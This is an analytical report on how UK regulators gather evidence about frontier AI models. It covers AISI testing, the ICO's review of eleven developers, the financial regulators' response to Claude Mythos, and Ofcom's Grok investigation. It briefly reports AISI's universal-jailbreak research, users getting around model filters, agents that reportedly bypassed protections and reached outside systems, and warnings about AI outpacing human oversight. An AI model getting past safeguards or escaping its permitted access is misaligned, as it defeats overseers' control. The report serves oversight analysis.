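Even if every developer had stopped cooperating in September, the AI Security Institute could have kept testing models already on sale, as it regularly does with the same tools. Its tests would have started later, but for many of the harms that regulators deal with, the delay would not matter much. An assistant that gives poor pension advice does its damage over months, so a test in launch week would still be useful. The delay is more serious for hacking, because criminals can start using a model on the day it comes out, and earlier tests allow defenders to prepare.

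AISI would also lose the helpful-only version and the ability to switch off filters. It could try to break the safeguards instead, and it is good at this. In February it published an automated method for producing "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. But if the attacks failed, testers would not know whether the safeguards had held or the model had nothing dangerous to reveal.

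Late testing is also impossible for a model that never goes on general sale. AISI could not have tested Mythos 5.1 through an ordinary customer account, because Anthropic restricted the model to approved partners. Developers tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so AISI depends most on their cooperation to test those models.

Testing open models, whose weights are published, is another way to see what AI can do. AISI compared leading open and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open models therefore show roughly what the best closed models could do about half a year ago. But in May AISI reported that the length of cyber task a frontier model can complete on its own was doubling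 every few months, so evidence that old could badly understate what the newest models can do.

AISI might also learn from American tests. A 2024 agreement with its US counterpart covers sharing research and access to models, and in July 2026 the two jointly assessed a model called Kimi K3. But Britain would then depend on a body with about an eighth of AISI's budget. If Politico's sources were right, the American reviewers would also look mainly for threats to American systems. They might not test how a model answers questions about British benefits, for example, because they would have no particular reason to do so.

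### Passing findings to regulators

In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that regulation by the existing regulators "will be informed by the AISI findings" (quoted in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). The government's factsheet, published a month earlier, does not list regulators among those who receive results in day-to-day work, but mentions them separately as bodies that respond to AI in the context of its use. Regulators do receive something, since Ofcom has described its contact with AISI as very helpful. But the minister's assurance was general, and the factsheet does not describe a procedure for carrying it out.

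The government can issue general warnings quickly. AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview in April, and two days later two ministers wrote to business leaders about the growing cyber threat from AI, saying that regulators would issue advice for the sectors they oversee (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). A regulator can write such advice without seeing any test data, because it only needs to know that AI has made skilled attacks easier and that firms should strengthen their defences.

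A regulator would need much more evidence to take enforcement action, based on the Astra result, against a firm that had built a product on the model. It would have to show that the product misbehaved with its filters on, in the version the firm was selling, while doing the work customers gave it. AISI's figure establishes none of this, because its testers were trying to answer a different question. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* would be even less useful, because it gives an average across 30 models and an enforcement case must concern a specific product.

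Some of AISI's other research is closer to what regulators need. In April it found that how users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it flatters or agrees with them. This matters for someone who has half decided to put her pension into one investment and types a message that invites the assistant to agree. In June AISI published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, covering five languages and both text and speech. It has also measured how much help models give in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The FCA could use AISI's free evaluation software to adapt this work for financial products, if it had staff who knew how.

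Confidentiality is a harder problem. Developers tell AISI about weaknesses in their safeguards partly because AISI cannot fine them. If it routinely passed those details to bodies that can, developers would have a good reason to share less, and under voluntary agreements they would be free to do so. AISI could instead give a regulator the test but not the result, and the regulator could run it on the product after release and rely on its own evidence. This would keep the developer's disclosures confidential, but the regulator would need a secure place to run the test and people to interpret it, and a small regulator may have more trouble getting those than getting the result itself.

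### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter from AISI, which he had asked the institute to publish that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street. AISI wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's conclusion that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though AISI remained "highly uncertain".

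It was blunter about current safety techniques, writing that they have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The passages that Burnham and the news agencies quoted are expert judgements and contain no test results, though the Astra and Mythos 5 findings are the sort of evidence that could support them. The passages are also more cautious than Burnham's talk of a tipping point.

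Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government had also put another £500m in the Budget towards AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go on testing.

AISI worries most about companies using AI to build new models inside their own laboratories, before there is a finished product to test. More money would help AISI run more tests, but it would not let the institute see this work. AISI would need to know how much of the research AI systems are doing, how closely staff check it and what has gone wrong. Under the present agreements, it learns these things only if the companies choose to tell it.

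## The data protection regulator's review of eleven model developers

Unlike AISI, the ICO has legal powers over the companies that build the models, wherever they handle the personal data of people in the UK. In 2025 and 2026 it questioned eleven of them about the personal data they use to train their models. In *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*, published on 8 October 2026, it reported that ten had improved their practices or promised to. The ten include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models AISI tests. The ICO seems to have examined mostly paperwork rather than the models themselves.

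### How the ICO chose the developers

The review followed a 2024 consultation on how data protection law applies to generative AI. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), Stephen Almond, the ICO's director of regulatory risk, reported "a serious lack of transparency" about training data and said that the ICO would now turn its attention to organisations that were not doing enough. The ICO expected companies to demonstrate how their transparency measures worked, according to the law firm Skadden's *ICO Publishes Outcomes of GenAI Consultation* (2025). The ICO had also asked for practical ways for people to exercise their rights over training data, but another law firm, Slaughter and May, noted that the regulator received no verifiable evidence of any.

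In 2025 the ICO set up a supervision programme for foundation models, which are large models that companies adapt for many purposes. These include frontier models and some less capable ones. The ICO says it identified eleven priority developers based on how likely they were to be breaking the law, their UK market share, and their use of higher-risk training data. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and X.AI, the maker of Grok. The programme "ran over two years", which presumably means parts of 2025 and 2026.

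The ICO did not explain in its announcement how it weighed the three criteria. It chose companies partly by how likely they were to be non-compliant, so its findings do not show how common the same faults are across the industry. However, these companies' models probably power most of the AI assistants that people in Britain use.

### What the ICO examined

The law firm TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) lists the parts of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, on which the ICO concentrated. One was the legal ground for using personal data. Developers that collect text from the web rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to identify a real purpose, show that they need the personal data to achieve it, and weigh that purpose against the effect on the people concerned. They record this reasoning in a legitimate interests assessment.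 Slaughter and May report that the ICO considers this the only ground available for training on scraped data, so a developer whose assessment fails has no legal basis for that training.

The ICO also looked at "special category" data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, for which the law sets stricter conditions. The remaining subjects were what developers tell people about the use of their data, and people's rights to see that data and object to its use.

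According to TLT, the ICO relied on information from the developers and on its own assessment of where the law was unclear. The faults it reported concern written assessments, privacy notices and procedures for handling requests. The ICO's announcement describes supervision and engagement, and neither it nor TLT's account mentions ICO staff testing a model or sampling a training dataset.

### What the ICO found

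Developers' legitimate interests assessments were often too general. They did not set out a specific interest for each type of personal data at each stage of development, and contained little evidence that the developer needed the data. TLT warns that a broad aim such as "improving AI products" is unlikely to satisfy the ICO, which also expects developers to consider less intrusive options such as synthetic data. Developers also had little evidence that their safeguards worked.

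A more basic problem was that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training datasets contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. This is perhaps unsurprising, given the billions of web pages to check. A developer that does not know what data it holds cannot properly respond when someone asks to see their own. A regulator can also learn less from the developer's documents, because nobody at the company has written down whether the datasets contain personal data.

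Privacy notices used phrases such as "training data may incidentally include personal data", which give the reader almost no information. Developers had scattered the information across several pages, and many notices did not make clear whether they applied to the developer's customers or to people whose data it had obtained elsewhere. Someone in the second group, whose old forum posts went into a training dataset, may never have used a chatbot and so may have no account settings in which to opt out. The ICO was also concerned about developers that refused all requests of a certain kind without considering them individually.

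The ICO considers that developers probably process special category data unless they can demonstrate otherwise. The law firm Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* identifies two exceptions that might sometimes permit this processing, one for information that people have clearly made public themselves and one for scientific research. Neither is likely to cover a whole dataset. For example, if a man mentions his brother's HIV diagnosis on a public forum, the brother has not made it public himself. Where no exception applies, the ICO recommends that developers avoid collecting the data or filter it out.

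The ICO also decided that a model can itself contain personal data. Hunton explain that the answer for each model depends on whether somebody could use it to single out a person, link records about the same person, or extract personal data. A company that runs a copy of such a model on its own computers could therefore have data protection duties for the personal data inside it, even if it did not develop the model.

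The ICO acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. This suggests that the regulator is not sure the largest developers can fully comply with the law as it stands. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* asked what happens when a company ignores the law but is very large. The ICO could reply that ordering ten developers to stop training would have led to years of litigation, and that negotiation produced some improvements sooner. It has also said that technical complexity is no excuse and that it will act where avoidable harms arise. But developers now know that the ICO sees some of their compliance difficulties as a matter for the government as well as for them.

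### What the ten developers changed

The ten developers "made, or committed to make" changes to their transparency information, their handling of people's rights and their assessments of safeguards. The ICO's announcement does not identify which companies had made changes and which had only committed to them.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives an example of each. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, and now explains the different purposes for which it processes personal data when developing a model. Apple has said it will add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment. Other developers have published separate privacy notices about model training or expanded their existing ones. TLT also mentions developers' commitments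 to provide evidence that their training approaches are effective, which would be the most useful to the ICO if the evidence is good.

These improvements help people who want to find out how companies use their data. Most of them are changes to how developers explain what they do. None of the published examples describes a developer deleting a dataset, retraining a model or withdrawing one.

DeepSeek's presence on the list is encouraging, because a Chinese company could have been hard to pursue if it had simply not replied.

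### The ICO's legal powers

The ICO could have used its legal powers to demand much of the information. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets it serve information notices, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes clear that it can use them to demand specified documents. A company told to provide an assessment therefore cannot send a summary instead.

An assessment notice is in effect a compulsory audit. It can require a company to let ICO staff onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, let them watch it processing personal data, and make employees available for interview. The ICO can also use one to order the technical reports from outside experts that the 2025 Act introduced. The Act also creates interview notices, which let the ICO question current or former employees when it suspects a breach. A former engineer may be the only person willing to explain where a dataset came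 from.

A company that defies an information or assessment notice risks a fine of up to £17.5m or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the ICO finds that a company has broken the law, it can fine the company or order it to change or stop what it is doing with the data.

The ICO's announcement does not mention using any of these powers on the ten developers. Compulsory audits were never likely because, according to Mondaq, the ICO planned formal audits only for police forces under the 2025 strategy behind the programme. The expert reports came too late for at least the early part of the review, because in February 2026 Malcolm was still describing them to MPs as something to look forward to. The commitments therefore appear to be voluntary, but the developers made them to a regulator that could have investigated and fined them.

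An audit might not have given the ICO the access that AISI has. ICO staff could inspect a training dataset under an assessment notice, but it is less clear whether they could make a developer run new experiments on a model. An expert's report might get around this limit if the expert had enough access. On-site inspection is also awkward when most of the engineers and servers are in the United States.

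### The investigation of X.AI

X.AI left the programme because the ICO began a formal investigation of it. The ICO announced this on 3 February 2026, along with an investigation of X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs the social network X in Europe. It acted after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images of children. Ofcom was already investigating under its own powers.

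The ICO is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok. It planned to gather evidence on their legal justifications, technical design choices and safeguards, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Opens Inquiry Into Grok AI Over Non-Consensual Sexual Imagery Allegations* (2026). This goes further than the published account of the wider review, because a design choice can be wrong even when the privacy notice describes it accurately. The ICO had reached no conclusion about any breach when it opened the investigations, and in October, eight months later, it said only that its Grok investigation was continuing.

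The ICO has not explained in detail why it paused its other work with X.AI. The likely reason is that a company that could be fined for its admissions will answer through its lawyers, which is also why developers are franker with AISI than they would be with a regulator. Because of the pause, the review has no published findings on how X.AI trains its models, although X.AI faced the most serious public allegations of any developer in the review.

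In its February announcement, the ICO listed information notices among its enforcement powers but did not say that it had served one on X.AI. It had asked both companies for urgent information in January.

### Checking whether the promises work

The ICO can check some of the ten developers' commitments by reading. Others need access to the training data or tests of the model.

| Aim | What documents can show | What they leave open |
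|---|---|---|
| Clearer privacy notices | The wording, and when it changed | Whether it accurately describes the training data |
| Stronger legitimate interests assessments | Whether the developer considered alternatives and gave evidence | Whether that evidence is sound |
| Easier requests to see data or object to its use | The procedure, response times and reasons for refusals | Whether the developer found all the data and stopped using it |
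| Less special category data in training | How the filter works, and the developer's own results | How much gets past the filter |
| Models that do not reveal personal data | The developer's test reports | Whether the model still reveals it when users try other wordings |

Privacy notices are the easiest to check. ICO staff can read them on developers' websites and could use software to detect changes, much as the ICO already automates checks on websites' cookies.

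Checking a filter requires samples of the filtered data. Suppose a developer collects a billion web pages, of which 1% contain health information about identifiable people, and says that its filter catches 95% of those. About 500,000 would remain, or one in every 2,000 pages. In a random sample of 10,000 filtered pages, a reviewer should find about five. If the filter caught only 80%, she should find about 20, enough to cast doubt on the claim. At a minute a page, one person could finish the review in just over four weeks. This is tedious but feasible, and the main obstacle is getting the sample.

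Testing whether a model reproduces personal data is harder. The ICO has explained that models can retain parts of their training data and repeat them without being asked, which is known as memorisation (summarised by Slaughter and May, 2024). It has since noted growing evidence that people can extract such data deliberately. This may include email signatures and passwords that happened to be on the web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*.

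An ICO tester with an ordinary account could give the model the first half of a web page that contains someone's contact details and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct answer might be a guess or come from a live web search, and a wrong one proves little because a filter may have blocked the right answer or a different prompt might have produced it. The tester would learn much more if the developer switched off search and filters and provided samples of the training data.

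The developer can also plant invented records before training starts. If the model later completes a random 12-digit number that appears only in those records, it has almost certainly memorised the number, since the chance of guessing it is one in a trillion. But a regulator has to arrange this in advance, so it doesn't help with a model that is already on sale.

Objections raise a different difficulty, because the ICO would have to search a developer's datasets to confirm that it had fully honoured one. Suppose a woman asks a developer to stop using her old blog, and the developer agrees. The ICO can read the confirmation it sends her. But to honour the objection fully, the developer has to find the blog in its datasets, along with any copies and long quotations on other sites, and leave them all out of future training.

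The model already on sale may still contain some of what she wrote. Retraining a large model for one person is extremely expensive. "Machine unlearning" techniques try to make a model behave as if it had never seen particular data. According to the ICO, most of the responses it received on the subject in 2024 treated these techniques as theoretical, and it is still monitoring whether they have matured. The usual alternative is a filter that stops the finished product from giving out certain information. Technology companies recommended filters to the ICO, but civil society groups doubted them because users can get around them with carefully worded prompts. As with AISI's tests of safeguards, a tester who asked about the blog and got nothing would not know whether the model no longer contained the text or a filter was blocking it.

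### How the ICO will monitor progress

The ICO says it is "monitoring developers' progress against their commitments". In its announcement, it gives no timetable, list of outstanding commitments or measure of success, and does not say whether monitoring will involve tests. Without a public list of each developer's commitments, people outside the ICO will find it hard to tell whether a developer has missed a deadline. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ICO intends to keep working with developers that "engage constructively". It also expects technical safeguards to improve, and is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

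A board has made the ICO's decisions since 30 September, in place of a single commissioner. The regulator is already turning its attention to AI agents. It opened a six-week call for evidence alongside the report, with a deadline of 20 November. It has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about recent incidents in which agents reportedly bypassed protections and gained access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

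The ICO has asked developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had in place at the time. Their answers should show how well they had prepared. The ICO would also need logs of the agents' actions to find out whether the agents reached anyone's personal data.

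## The financial regulators and Claude Mythos

The ICO can question AI developers because they handle personal data. The financial regulators had no comparable power over Anthropic, which was neither a bank nor an insurer, when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws largely by itself. Banks depend on enormous amounts of software, and the danger was that somebody else might use such a model to attack them. Because the regulators supervise the likely victims, they could find out how well British firms had prepared for an attack, but they seem to have relied on others to learn what the model could do.

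The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA share this work. The Treasury leads within government on the resilience of the financial sector, and the Bank supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

### Warnings between April and July

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said in April that he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 15 May the three authorities said in a joint statement that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster, keep track of software from outside suppliers and be able to recover quickly from an attack.

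The FCA and its partners added that they did not intend to set new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie still advised firms to take the statement seriously, because supervisors would now judge firms' existing controls against a more dangerous threat. A bank that ignored the warning and then suffered a breach would have trouble arguing that it was unforeseeable.

The rules on operational resilience already give supervisors a lot of information. A bank has to identify its important services, such as card payments, and decide how long each could stop before customers or markets suffered intolerable harm. It also has to know which technology and suppliers each service depends on, and test whether it could recover in time. Supervisors can examine all of this without knowing which model an attacker might use.

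The Bank also worked through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry forum it co-chairs with the trade body UK Finance. In May the group brought firms together with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. It published guidance for firms in June.

On 9 July, Bailey (2026) set out the Bank's thinking to the chair of the Commons Treasury Committee in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*. He was fairly measured about attacks, arguing that success in a simulation did not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank, and that the most powerful models were expensive to run and available only to trusted partners. He did not expect these limits to last, partly because similar abilities would probably reach open models with much weaker safeguards.

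He also described how AI could disrupt the financial system without an attack. If models uncover far more flaws, banks and their suppliers will have to change their systems more often and more quickly. Any rushed change can cause an outage, and many firms may make the same change to the same software in the same week.

### The American export restriction

Between the joint statement and Bailey's letter, the American ban on foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 took both models out of service for eighteen days. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had released them on 9 June, Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. The ban, ordered on 12 June, cited national security and applied even to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

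Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It said it had to do so to be sure of complying. Software companies do not normally sort their users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed a way to do so. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives protested in an open letter that the order took the strongest tools away from the people defending computer systems.

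A British bank that had started using either model to search its own code would have had to stop, and neither the Bank nor the FCA could have prevented this. The resilience rules do cover the sudden loss of a supplier, since they focus on the effects of a disruption rather than its cause. For a bank trying the models out, an eighteen-day interruption was probably a nuisance. It would have been much more serious for a bank that relied on them to check all new software before release.

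The episode seems to have changed how British officials talked about AI. In *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that senior people at the Bank and the FCA had begun to question whether existing frameworks could cope with increasingly autonomous systems and growing cyber threats. Bailey told Hillier that some limits on access were an important part of managing the danger, but that the risks would cross borders and countries needed to co-operate. The National (2026) reported that he called for international co-operation again at the end of August.

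### Who tested the model

Bailey's letter is the fullest public account of where the Bank got its information. He listed supervised firms, AI providers, AISI and the NCSC as sources, and did not mention any test of Mythos by the Bank itself. He referred Hillier to two pieces of evidence of what the models could do, AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software by 22 May. Some of those candidates may turn out to be harmless or not to be flaws at all.

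The Bank may have used advanced models to protect its own systems. Bailey wrote that it was dealing directly with leading AI providers and "learning from the advanced capabilities of these new models", but he did not name the models or say what staff had done with them. Defending the Bank's own systems is also different from evaluating a model for the whole sector. The FCA's publications on the subject also draw on AISI and on what firms reported, and do not describe any testing of Mythos by FCA staff.

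Neither regulator is therefore likely to have tested Mythos, though they could have done so privately. Access was the most obvious obstacle, since Anthropic decided who could use the model. The regulators would also have needed a secure laboratory and people with unusual skills, both of which AISI already had.

A second laboratory test would have added little to what AISI's test already offered for warning banks. The regulators would have found it more useful to test how well a particular bank's defences would hold up against the model, which AISI had not done. This would have meant running the model against a realistic copy of the bank's systems, with the bank's consent and its confidential technical information. Some firms were already running frontier models against parts of their own systems, so the regulators asked them what they had found.

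### What firms told the regulators

On 2 September, the FCA and the Bank of England both published what they had heard, but neither set new rules. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* summarises its conversations with firms that were using, testing or preparing for these models. The Bank's *Frontier AI* (2026) draws on discussions in its Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum.

Firms told the FCA that the value they got depended less on the model than on its "harness", meaning the tools, data, checks and restrictions around it. The Bank of England wrote more cautiously that the harness might matter as much as the model. A harness determines which code the model can read, whether it can touch live systems, how it tests a suspected flaw and who receives the result. Without a good harness, firms said, a model could produce long lists of technically possible weaknesses that nobody could confirm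 or rank by importance.

Finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. Suppose a model reports 1,000 possible flaws a month in a bank's software and reviewers dismiss 80% of them, leaving 200 real ones. If the bank's engineers can safely repair at most 120 a month, the backlog grows by 80 every month. The bank could hire more engineers or test its repairs less thoroughly, but less testing would make outages more likely.

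Firms also told the FCA that models could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. Banks commonly rank flaws by severity and repair the worst first, which works badly if an attacker can get in by combining three low-ranked flaws. Several firms had started to rank flaws instead by the disruption a complete attack could cause.

The Bank's article concentrates on how to build a harness. A model finds more when it has access to a firm's source code and security plans, but these are also the materials most valuable to a thief. Firms were therefore withholding some material from the models and running the models in isolated copies of their systems. Some were considering software that sends each task to the most suitable model, which also makes it easier to replace a model. The Bank did not connect this with the events of June, but a firm with such software could have moved its work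 to another company's model when Anthropic's went offline.

These accounts are useful but hard to weigh. The FCA did not publish how many firms it had spoken to, which models they used or how often the models were wrong. Firms also have a reason to sound well prepared when they talk to their supervisor, although many admitted to weaknesses. Supervisors know more than they publish, since Bailey told Hillier that he could not disclose information about individual firms. But even the confidential information describes the model only as banks experience it. A bank can report that Mythos found a flaw in its payment system, but only Anthropic's records could show how many people elsewhere have asked Mythos to attack such a system, or how often Anthropic's safeguards stopped them.

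### The Treasury Committee and critical third parties

MPs wanted the authorities to move faster even before Mythos. In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA for waiting to see how AI developed. It also emphasised the need to put the critical third parties regime into practice. This regime lets the financial regulators oversee a technology supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. An outage at a cloud provider in October 2025 had affected many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

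The regulators' rules for these suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025 but covered no companies for eighteen months, because the Treasury had not designated any. It announced the first four in July 2026, and oversight began on 13 July. The four are Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK, all subsidiaries that provide cloud services and other technology. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list, though the Treasury can add companies at any time and the law sets no maximum number.

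Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says the regulators can gather information from these suppliers, and make and enforce rules for them. But these powers cover only the resilience of the critical services that a company provides to UK finance. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) distinguishes designation from authorisation, the permission a bank or insurer needs to operate.

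| Company | Position after the July designations | What the financial regulators can get |
|---|---|---|
| A British bank | Authorised | Details of its AI use, cyber defences, recovery tests and suppliers |
| Google Cloud EMEA, or another of the four | Designated but not authorised | Information, test results and incident reports about its critical services to UK finance |
| Anthropic | Neither | Mostly what it chooses to share, and what its customers in finance know |

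Google is an awkward case because it develops Gemini as well as selling cloud services. If banks came to depend on Gemini through Google Cloud, the regulators could reasonably ask how Google would keep the service running. It is much less clear that they could ask how Google had trained Gemini, or whether Gemini gave customers bad advice.

The Treasury could also designate an AI developer if enough of the financial system depended on it. This would help if a widely used model failed and caused outages at dozens of banks. It would do less about the danger that Mythos posed in April, because designation covers suppliers that banks rely on, and a hacker could use a model like Mythos against a bank that had never bought anything from Anthropic.

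The Bank had replied to the committee on 1 April that it was working AI scenarios into its tests of the financial sector, including system-wide cyber stress tests, in which firms and authorities work through a severe attack together. In July Bailey added that these exercises would probably need to focus more on attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The Bank was also considering whether to raise its expectations for the systems behind the most critical services, such as being able to rebuild them from scratch in an isolated environment, or having a stand-in that could provide a minimum level of service.

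Hillier had also asked who was in charge. Bailey answered that the regulators, the government and the national security authorities shared responsibility for cyber resilience in finance, with the Treasury as lead department. His description was accurate, but it would do little to reassure a committee that had complained about slow decisions.

### The Mills Review and general-purpose models

Three days before Bailey's letter, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. He had started work before Mythos and received 140 written submissions. The review's discussion of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people increasingly ask about money, attracted the most attention. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommended that the FCA examine how people use these assistants for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt,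 and whether the "regulatory perimeter", the boundary around activities that need FCA authorisation, is still in the right place.

Mills wanted the FCA to finish this within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), told clients that the FCA would carry out the review, but the FCA presented all seven of Mills's recommendations as matters for its board and executives to consider.

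Mills's argument rests largely on a consumer survey. About 26% of respondents trusted general-purpose assistants for financial advice, and few realised they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice was bad. The 58-year-old who lost her pension after following an assistant's suggestion would be one of these people. An authorised adviser who made the same suggestion would have had to show that it suited her. Authorised firms complained to Mills that the rules stop them from offering support as personal as an assistant's, while the assistant's developer has no equivalent duties. This difference in duties will matter more if developers start charging financial companies for recommendations, because customers may not be able to tell advice from advertising.

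If the perimeter turned out to be in the wrong place, the FCA could clarify its guidance or ask the government to change the law. Mills also suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity within the FCA's rules without requiring the company to get full authorisation. He would also like the FCA to have some of the CMA's powers over digital markets and consumer protection, and to be able to use the critical third parties regime for problems that do not threaten the whole system.

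Much of the case against regulating the models comes from Mills himself. He concluded that the overall framework remained sound. The firms and others who responded did not want to replace it, but wanted to know how the present rules applied to AI. The law already covers regulated activities whatever the technology. Mills had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. General consumer law may also help some people who lose money, although the Law Commission has questioned how well it works for AI.

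Regulation could also take help away from people who have no other source of it. Only about 9% of consumers pay for traditional financial advice. If developers responded to regulation by making their assistants refuse every question about pensions, some users would avoid a bad investment, but many others would lose a free explanation of how pensions work.

People who want new legislation disagree about what it should do. The financial news service GlobalCapital argued in *The UK needs better AI governance*, published after the summer's AI-led hacks, that Britain's light-touch approach looked untenable. But it also conceded that an AI bill might fail in practice, because the internet and financial markets cross borders, and would then only add to firms' burden.

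The survey supports a review more strongly than it supports new rules. It shows that people trust the assistants, but not how many have lost money by doing so. The FCA would need evidence of harm to justify moving its regulatory perimeter, but the best evidence is in the conversation logs of developers outside that perimeter. The FCA could start by testing the assistants itself and asking developers for aggregated figures on the financial questions people ask.

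Mills also thought that the FCA might need to be able to evaluate models independently, "rather than relying solely on firms’ or providers’ own assessments". He proposed building this capability in the FCA's AI Lab, which already works with firms on new uses of AI. The Lab would assess current and emerging models in financial settings, with help from developers and researchers. He wanted the capability to stay small, without large-scale infrastructure, and not to certify models or duplicate existing tests.

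Mills also recommended AI tools that would search data from many firms in near real time for problems that no single firm can see. Human supervisors would decide what to do about them. Suppose 40 lenders use the same model, and each normally receives about 20 complaints a month about refused loans. An update makes the model slightly worse, and complaints at each lender rise to 23. Any one lender would put this down to chance. Across all 40, however, the monthly total would rise from about 800 to 920, which is well outside normal variation if the complaints are independent of one another.

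This would require firms to send the FCA better data more often, and somebody would have to record which model each firm was using. Mills warned that regulators may have limited visibility of how many firms depend on the same model. But the FCA already supervises the lenders, so it could start collecting complaints data without any developer's help. To evaluate a restricted model such as Mythos, however, FCA staff would still need Anthropic to give them access.

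## Ofcom, Grok and the power to demand tests

Ofcom depends less than the FCA on a technology company's willingness to help. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order an online service to run a test and can watch the results remotely as they come in. These are probably the strongest technical powers of any UK regulator, although the CMA has something similar for the largest digital firms. But Ofcom can use them only for its work under the Act, which doesn't cover some AI chatbots. This gap became a practical problem in January 2026, when people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children.

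### The investigation of X

Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes reports from late 2025 that the chatbot Grok would alter photographs of real people, including children, to remove their clothes. Users could ask for this on the social network X, where Grok has its own account. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images online and works to get them removed, said Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

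Outsiders could study some of this without X's cooperation, because posts on X are mostly public. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Reuters found Grok kept generating sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

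The investigation concerns X's legal duties rather than the model itself. X had to assess the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, take proportionate steps to prevent users from seeing it, and remove it swiftly, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains. Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests in the week after it opened the case, and sent more later. It has been examining how X assessed the risk, how easily users could report illegal content, and how X's moderators handled reports. Ofcom's published updates do not mention a test of Grok itself.

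In October Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done "until we got into the investigation" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). AI Forensics and Reuters could find out what Grok produced, but not whether anyone at X had considered the risk beforehand or what its staff did with complaints. Ofcom needed its legal powers to find that out.

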